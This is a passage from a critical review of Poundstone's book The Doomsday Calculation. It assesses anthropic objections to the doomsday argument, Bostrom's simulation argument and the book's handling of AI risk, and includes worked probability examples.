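You are back at even odds. The same cancellation works for any totals and any prior, so the chance of an early end is whatever you would estimate from risks such as asteroids and wars.

Olum defends the assumption with a thought experiment. You are one of a large pool of volunteers. The experimenter tosses a coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in room 7. If she chose people at random from the pool, being chosen is strong evidence for tails, and your low room number exactly cancels that evidence. If she had promised you a place either way, being in a room is no evidence about the coin, and the low number makes heads about 99% likely. The doomsday argument works only if your existence was guaranteed, like the promised place, and Olum sees no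 reason to think anyone's was.

Olum also borrows a case from Bostrom. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and damaging the Earth, and we firmly resolve to colonise space if it does. An explosion would then lead to a vast future population and make us extraordinarily early humans. Doomsday reasoning therefore implies that our resolution makes the explosion unlikely, even if any explosion would already have happened and its light just hasn't reached us. Olum takes this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

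*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different argument. It describes an observer, Alice, by all of her details, including her birth rank *k*. The person at rank *k* is equally likely to have the rest of Alice's details whatever the total number of people, as long as that total is at least *k*. Her existence therefore rules out totals below *k* but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. This is close to what Briggs said about the ball in the bag, except that he refuses to supply a prior and the paper keeps one.

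The main reply to Olum is that his assumption favours populous hypotheses far too strongly. Bostrom imagines physicists about to run an experiment to decide between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times more observers than the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the larger universe is already a trillion times more likely. Olum would side with the philosopher if the theories really were equally likely before observers were counted. He also suggests that a theory might deserve less prior credence the larger the universe it proposes, which would offset the advantage it gains from having more observers.

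That suggestion is risky for him. If we also discounted large human populations in proportion to their size, the discount would cancel the self-indication factor and restore the full doomsday shift. He would have to explain why the discount applies to universes but not to the human future.

Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, reply that Olum's defence of the assumption fails, but they don't conclude that the doomsday argument succeeds. They think one can consistently reject both the assumption and the argument. So a person can resist the argument without siding with the presumptuous philosopher, but they need another explanation of where it goes wrong.

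### Who belongs in the reference class?

Bostrom looks for that account in the choice of reference class. In *The Doomsday Argument* he says the argument follows "given that we use the universal reference class", which includes all observers. If your class contained only people born at about the same time as you, you would expect a birth rank of around 100 billion however many people came later, so you could learn nothing about the total from your actual rank. Bostrom doesn't think we have to use the universal class, so he regards the argument as inconclusive.

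In *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) uses a toy model to show how much the choice matters. The model has four possible histories: humans never evolve; they evolve and soon die out; they displace the rest of the biosphere and then die out; or they become spacefaring posthumans. A human living early on can rule out only the first, so if all four were equally likely at first, the chance that humans soon die out is one in three.

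If she instead reasons as a random member of a class containing humans and posthumans, the probability that doom comes soon rises to 68% (Hanson mistakenly prints 72%). With humans alone, it is 60%. If monkeys count too, it drops to 32%, slightly less than if she had never heard of the doomsday argument. Hanson finds no satisfactory principle for choosing among these classes. He adds that it is hard to make sense of the procedure without picturing souls waiting for God to assign them bodies. When he lets "I" be any arrangement of matter, including a rock, the probability returns to one in three.

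### Judging the book

Most of these objections predate the book, so Poundstone could have answered them. According to Leon, the book covers Gott's omission of priors, Caves's point about characteristic durations, and Bostrom's work. Leon doesn't mention Olum or the self-indication assumption. The book also includes the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which raises the same issue, because counting possible wakings as Olum counts possible people gives a one-in-three chance of heads.

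Leon's summary also gives only the milder part of Caves's argument, that the method works for things without a typical lifespan. Someone who reads only the summary could reasonably think that humanity qualifies. Caves also argues that the Copernican principle provides no support for predictions about things of known age, and that Gott's rule holds only where a particular prior fits.

Poundstone reports his opponents' conclusions honestly. In his FAQ, he says that the people who call the argument a fallacy outnumber its inventors and are "no-less prominent". On page 273 of the book, he correctly says that Bostrom "does not believe a doomsday shift is justified". But Bostrom also says in *The Doomsday Argument* that "Gott's version is incorrect", and considers Leslie's version a great improvement on it. He points out that a terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight shouldn't use Gott's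 formula to predict how long it will last. Poundstone defends Gott's version, and nothing in the FAQ indicates that Bostrom thinks it is the weaker of the two.

The publicity is less fair than the book. Poundstone's American publisher says that Bayes' theorem can "lay odds on" how long humanity will survive. According to the *Journal*'s subheading, which Amazing Facts reproduces, the equation "predicts the demise of humankind". Bayes' theorem can't do either without a prior, and Poundstone reaches 760 years without stating one. The claim can be defended by supplying the 1/*N* prior afterwards. But nobody disputes the theorem, so crediting it with the forecast makes the forecast seem equally well established, and leaves out the prior that Briggs, Caves and Olum object to. Publishers and newspapers usually write such copy themselves, though Poundstone's FAQ also presents the argument as Bayesian.

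## Does it treat the simulation argument and AI risk fairly?

Poundstone gets the origin of the simulation argument wrong, but he notices an assumption in it that people often miss. On artificial intelligence, reviewers found him clear and fairly balanced, though the doomsday argument has much less to do with AI than its place in the book suggests. Both subjects involve Nick Bostrom, who devised the simulation argument and later wrote *Superintelligence*, about machines far more intelligent than humans.

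### Bostrom's fraction

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with the computing power that a much more advanced "posthuman" civilisation would have. Such a civilisation might use some of that power to run simulations of its ancestors, with conscious people in them. The simulators could save computing power by leaving out the inside of the Earth and filling in microscopic detail only when someone looked through a microscope, so most of the computation would go into simulating brains.

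He estimates that a human brain performs 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. He multiplies this by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and gets 10^33 to 10^36 operations for all of human history. The product is about 10^34 to 10^37, but the error doesn't affect the argument. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second. Even at the top of the corrected range, it could simulate a billion human histories in about four hours.

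Let *f*_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, *f*_I the fraction of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and *N*_I the average number each of them runs. If each simulation has about as many people as an original history, the fraction of people like us who live in simulations is:

*f*_sim = *f*_P *f*_I *N*_I / (*f*_P *f*_I *N*_I + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman, that one in a thousand of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and that each interested one runs a billion. The product is 1,000, so *f*_sim is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Because each interested civilisation could run so many simulations, *f*_sim is small only if almost no civilisations become posthuman or almost none of those are interested. Bostrom's three possibilities follow: almost no civilisations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations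 run ancestor-simulations, or we almost certainly live in a simulation.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know which of his argument's three possibilities is true. In the paper he suggests dividing your confidence "roughly evenly" among them. When the physicist and podcaster Sean Carroll asked him in *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation* whether we are probably simulated, Bostrom answered, "I tend to punt on that question." Poundstone's publisher promises that Bayes' theorem can "lay odds on" whether we live in "a Matrix-like counterfeit of reality". Bostrom's argument doesn't supply those odds, which would require separate evidence about how civilisations develop and what they want.

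### Did the idea come from Wolfram?

Poundstone writes that the modern simulation hypothesis is "generally traced to" the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram and his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. But Bostrom had drafted his paper before that book came out. The paper was published in 2003, but its heading dates the first version to 2001, and a footnote cites a 2001 article by Robin Hanson that responded to a privately circulated draft.

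The word "generally" is doubtful too. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) names Bostrom as the first to propose the hypothesis. McCabe's *Universe creation on a computer* (2018) starts instead with the physicist Frank Tipler and treats Bostrom's hypothesis as a related one.

The bigger problem is that Wolfram and Bostrom were writing about different things. *Alan Turing's Legacy* (2012) places Wolfram in a tradition that began with Konrad Zuse, who suggested in 1967 that the universe computes its own behaviour, possibly as a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to simple rules). On this view, physics is fundamentally computation and doesn't require a programmer or an outside machine that somebody could switch off. Bostrom's hypothesis requires both, and the simulators' universe may have different physics from ours.

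This affects what would count as evidence. Poundstone describes Wolfram's idea as testable because physicists might find "pixelization" in subatomic physics. Such a discovery would suggest that space is made of discrete units, as Zuse's picture implies, but not that anyone had built it. Failing to find pixels would do little to undermine Bostrom's argument, since his simulators could add detail when needed and edit the brain of anyone who noticed a mistake. When Carroll asked Bostrom what evidence there could be, he imagined a window popping up in front of you with a link for more information.

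### Strong AI as a fourth leg

Poundstone handles the argument's hidden assumption better. He writes that Bostrom's trilemma "takes strong AI as a given" (p. 173), so perhaps people should call it a "quadrilemma". "Strong AI" is the philosopher John Searle's term for the view that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, although many people use it loosely for any machine with human-level intelligence.

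Poundstone is nearly right in Searle's sense. Bostrom devotes a section of the paper to "substrate-independence", the idea that a mind could run on silicon as well as on neurons, and says he takes it as given. But he needs only a modest version, that copying a brain's computations in fine detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would produce experiences. He doesn't need to hold that every program that behaves like a person is conscious.

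The looser sense of "strong AI" fits Bostrom's argument less well. The argument doesn't require anyone to design an intelligence from scratch, and Bostrom says it works equally well if the necessary technology is hundreds of thousands of years away. Doubting that human-level AI is coming soon is therefore no reason to reject the argument.

The fourth part of the argument, substrate-independence, matters because some critics reject it. McCabe argues that a digital simulation of a physical system never amounts to the system itself, so nobody could live inside one. If he is right, we aren't simulated, however many simulations civilisations run. Bostrom told Carroll that he thinks most philosophers of mind, computer scientists and physicists accept substrate-independence, and that his paper "just makes that assumption". Poundstone's account is therefore accurate here, and more helpful than the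 many summaries that list only the three possibilities.

Carroll accepts the assumption but worries that a convincing simulation of a brain might need almost as many atoms as the brain itself. Bostrom replies that the simulation only has to be good enough for the person inside not to notice, and that a thousand or so numbers might be enough to represent a synapse. Carroll also points out that simulations needing little computing power should outnumber those needing a lot, in which case most observers would live in the crudest possible worlds. Bostrom answers that this depends on the simulators' purposes, which might require more detail. That is possible, but it means we can't use the argument to predict what kind of simulation to expect.

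### A weaker assumption than the doomsday argument's

In his FAQ, Poundstone lists the "Matrix simulation" question among the "most significant applications" of doomsday reasoning. In his paper, Bostrom explicitly denies that the simulation and doomsday arguments share the same controversial premise.

The doomsday argument requires you to reason as if you were a random member of everyone who will ever live, even though you know that you live in the early twenty-first century. Bostrom's simulation argument needs a weaker assumption. If 30% of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, and you have never had your genes sequenced, you should think there is a 30% chance that you carry it. Similarly, if 99.9% of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and nothing in your experience shows which group you belong to, you should be 99.9% confident that you live in one.

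Bostrom can therefore accept the simulation argument while doubting the doomsday argument, as he does in the interview with Carroll. Rejecting the doomsday argument's premise doesn't refute the simulation argument, but a reader who sees them as two uses of one idea could easily think it does.

They do both concern humanity's future. If almost no civilisations become posthuman, we probably won't either, though we might survive for a long time at roughly our present level. Bostrom writes that we may hope we are simulated, because that would remove one reason to expect that we won't become posthuman. But he adds that simulating a posthuman civilisation might take so much computing power that the simulators would shut us down just as we were about to become one.

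### The AI chapters and their readers

Leon found three camps in Poundstone's treatment of AI: people who say we should fear it, people who say we shouldn't, and others, including Bostrom, with "a more balanced argument". Bostrom is still worried, though. He told Carroll that the arrival of superintelligence may be the most important transition in human history, and that researchers should work on making such systems understand human goals.

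David Wineberg took only the first camp's view from the book. He writes in his review that AI could run humanity "off the planet as redundant" and that "once it starts writing software on its own, the game is over", and he sees nothing to stop the race. Leon's description suggests that Wineberg mistook one side of a debate for the book's conclusion. Another NetGalley reader concluded "I feel fine", taking comfort from the book's account of institutes that work to prevent catastrophe.

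In a February 2020 Goodreads review, Chris Esposo made the milder criticism that people who already knew Bostrom's work on controlling advanced AI would be better off reading Bostrom's own book.

One passage does tilt towards alarm. On page 207, Poundstone discusses the "singularity", a term that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used when recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology. He quotes Ulam's description of a point "beyond which human affairs…could not continue", and comments that the singularity "could be another name for doomsday". The ellipsis replaces the words "as we know them". Ulam was describing a drastic change in human life that people might survive, but without those words he seems to be describing extinction.

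The 2023 blog post *The Doomsday Calculation by William Poundstone* said the book's account of AI seemed "clear and precise" but objected to the fears themselves. It described language models as "input-driven tools" that produced plausible text and were "not self-directed". It argued that there was "not even a path" from these tools to a machine that makes its own plans, only a bold assumption.

That description is out of date. Developers now run language models as agents. A person sets a task, and the model plans the steps, uses software tools and adjusts its plan based on the results.

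Such agents aren't self-directed in the sense of choosing their ultimate goals, since people set their tasks, but they do choose many of the steps. So there is at least some path from text generators to machines that plan and act, though this doesn't show that such machines could or would wipe out humanity.

### What birth ranks imply about AI

The newspaper reviewer on RealClearBooks lists the threat of AI among the subjects to which Poundstone applies "doomsday-style arguments". But the doomsday argument can't identify AI as a threat, because, as Poundstone writes in his Vox essay, it "doesn't tell what's going to kill us". Anyone applying it to AI has to start with a probability from another source.

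Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI will drive humanity extinct this century, after a total of 200 billion births, and a 90% chance that humanity will survive long enough to reach 200 trillion. Bostrom uses the same figures in his interview with Carroll, but for extinction from any cause. Under the self-sampling assumption, your birth rank is 1,000 times more likely on the smaller total. The odds of extinction through AI become:

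(0.1 / 0.9) × 1,000 ≈ 111 to 1

That is a probability of about 99%. The self-indication assumption, on which your existence favours larger populations, adds a factor of 1,000 in the other direction:

(0.1 / 0.9) × 1,000 × (1/1,000) = 1 to 9

The probability is again 10%. The difference between 10% and 99% comes entirely from a dispute about how to reason from your own existence, and the numbers would be the same for an asteroid as for AI.

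The shift also doesn't help anyone decide which danger to work on. For example, the starting probabilities might be 10% for early extinction through AI, 5% for early extinction through nuclear war and 85% for a long future. With the same totals, self-sampling raises the probability for AI to about 66% and for nuclear war to about 33%. Extinction through AI is still exactly twice as likely as extinction through nuclear war, because the argument multiplies the probability of every early ending by the same factor.

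AI also raises a difficulty that asteroids don't, because machines that replaced us might be conscious and very numerous. If they belong to your reference class, an AI takeover could be followed by trillions of observers. Suppose the total number of observers were 200 trillion whether or not machines replaced us. Your early rank would then be equally surprising either way, and the 10% would stay at 10% even under self-sampling. So a believer in the doomsday argument must also decide whether artificial minds belong in the reference class.

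A blogger who read the book in July 2019 complained that the probability of a rogue AI is "subject to opinion", and warned of "garbage in, garbage out". The blogger reread it in January 2025 and still held that view. The complaint is fair, because the calculation takes the 10% probability as given and offers no way to check it.

Poundstone remarks that, given AI and the other risks, even odds of surviving another 760 years may seem "pretty good!" That makes sense on Gott's version of the doomsday argument, which gives humanity about a 12% chance of ending within the next century from all causes combined. Someone who already puts the risk from AI alone at 10% won't find that shocking. But the Carter–Leslie version can raise that person's 10% to 99%, so Poundstone's optimism depends on which version you use.

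On page 273, Poundstone reports that Bostrom gives humanity a three in four chance of long-term survival, and adds in the same sentence that Bostrom rejects the doomsday shift. Without that addition, the estimate would be very misleading. If an early end meant a total of 200 billion births and survival meant 200 trillion, self-sampling would raise the chance of an early end from 25% to 99.7%.

Bostrom's concern about AI rests on what superintelligent machines might do, not on birth ranks. When Carroll suggested that the doomsday argument might be a reason to found institutes that work to avert catastrophe, Bostrom replied, "Good idea, independently."

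### Did existential-risk writers take it up?

The book seems to have made little impression on people who write about existential risks, the threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Pablo Stafforini, a researcher associated with the effective altruism movement, posted passages from it on his website, including those about Wolfram, the quadrilemma and the singularity, and John Leslie's remark that "you very seldom get papers saying somebody is right". He evidently found the book worth quoting, but he may not have agreed with it.

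Posts about the book itself are hard to find on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk and probability, but the doomsday argument does come up there. In *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), the essayist Gwern counted 44 earlier mentions of it in the forum's sixteen years and, as a joke, applied Gott's method to them. The median forecast was another 44 mentions, ending in 2041. Alexey Turchin had used a similar calculation to predict that people who believe in the doomsday argument would disappear in 2043.

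More serious writers have continued to work on the doomsday argument independently of Poundstone. A LessWrong post, *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, blames the argument's conclusion on leaving out almost everything you know about yourself, including when you live. The philosopher Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, replaces birth rank with importance. He reasons that it would be surprising if we were among the most important people who will ever exist, so perhaps humanity won't outlast the present era. He thinks this version avoids the "crucial flaw" in Carter and Leslie's, but that we could escape its conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can influence the distant future.
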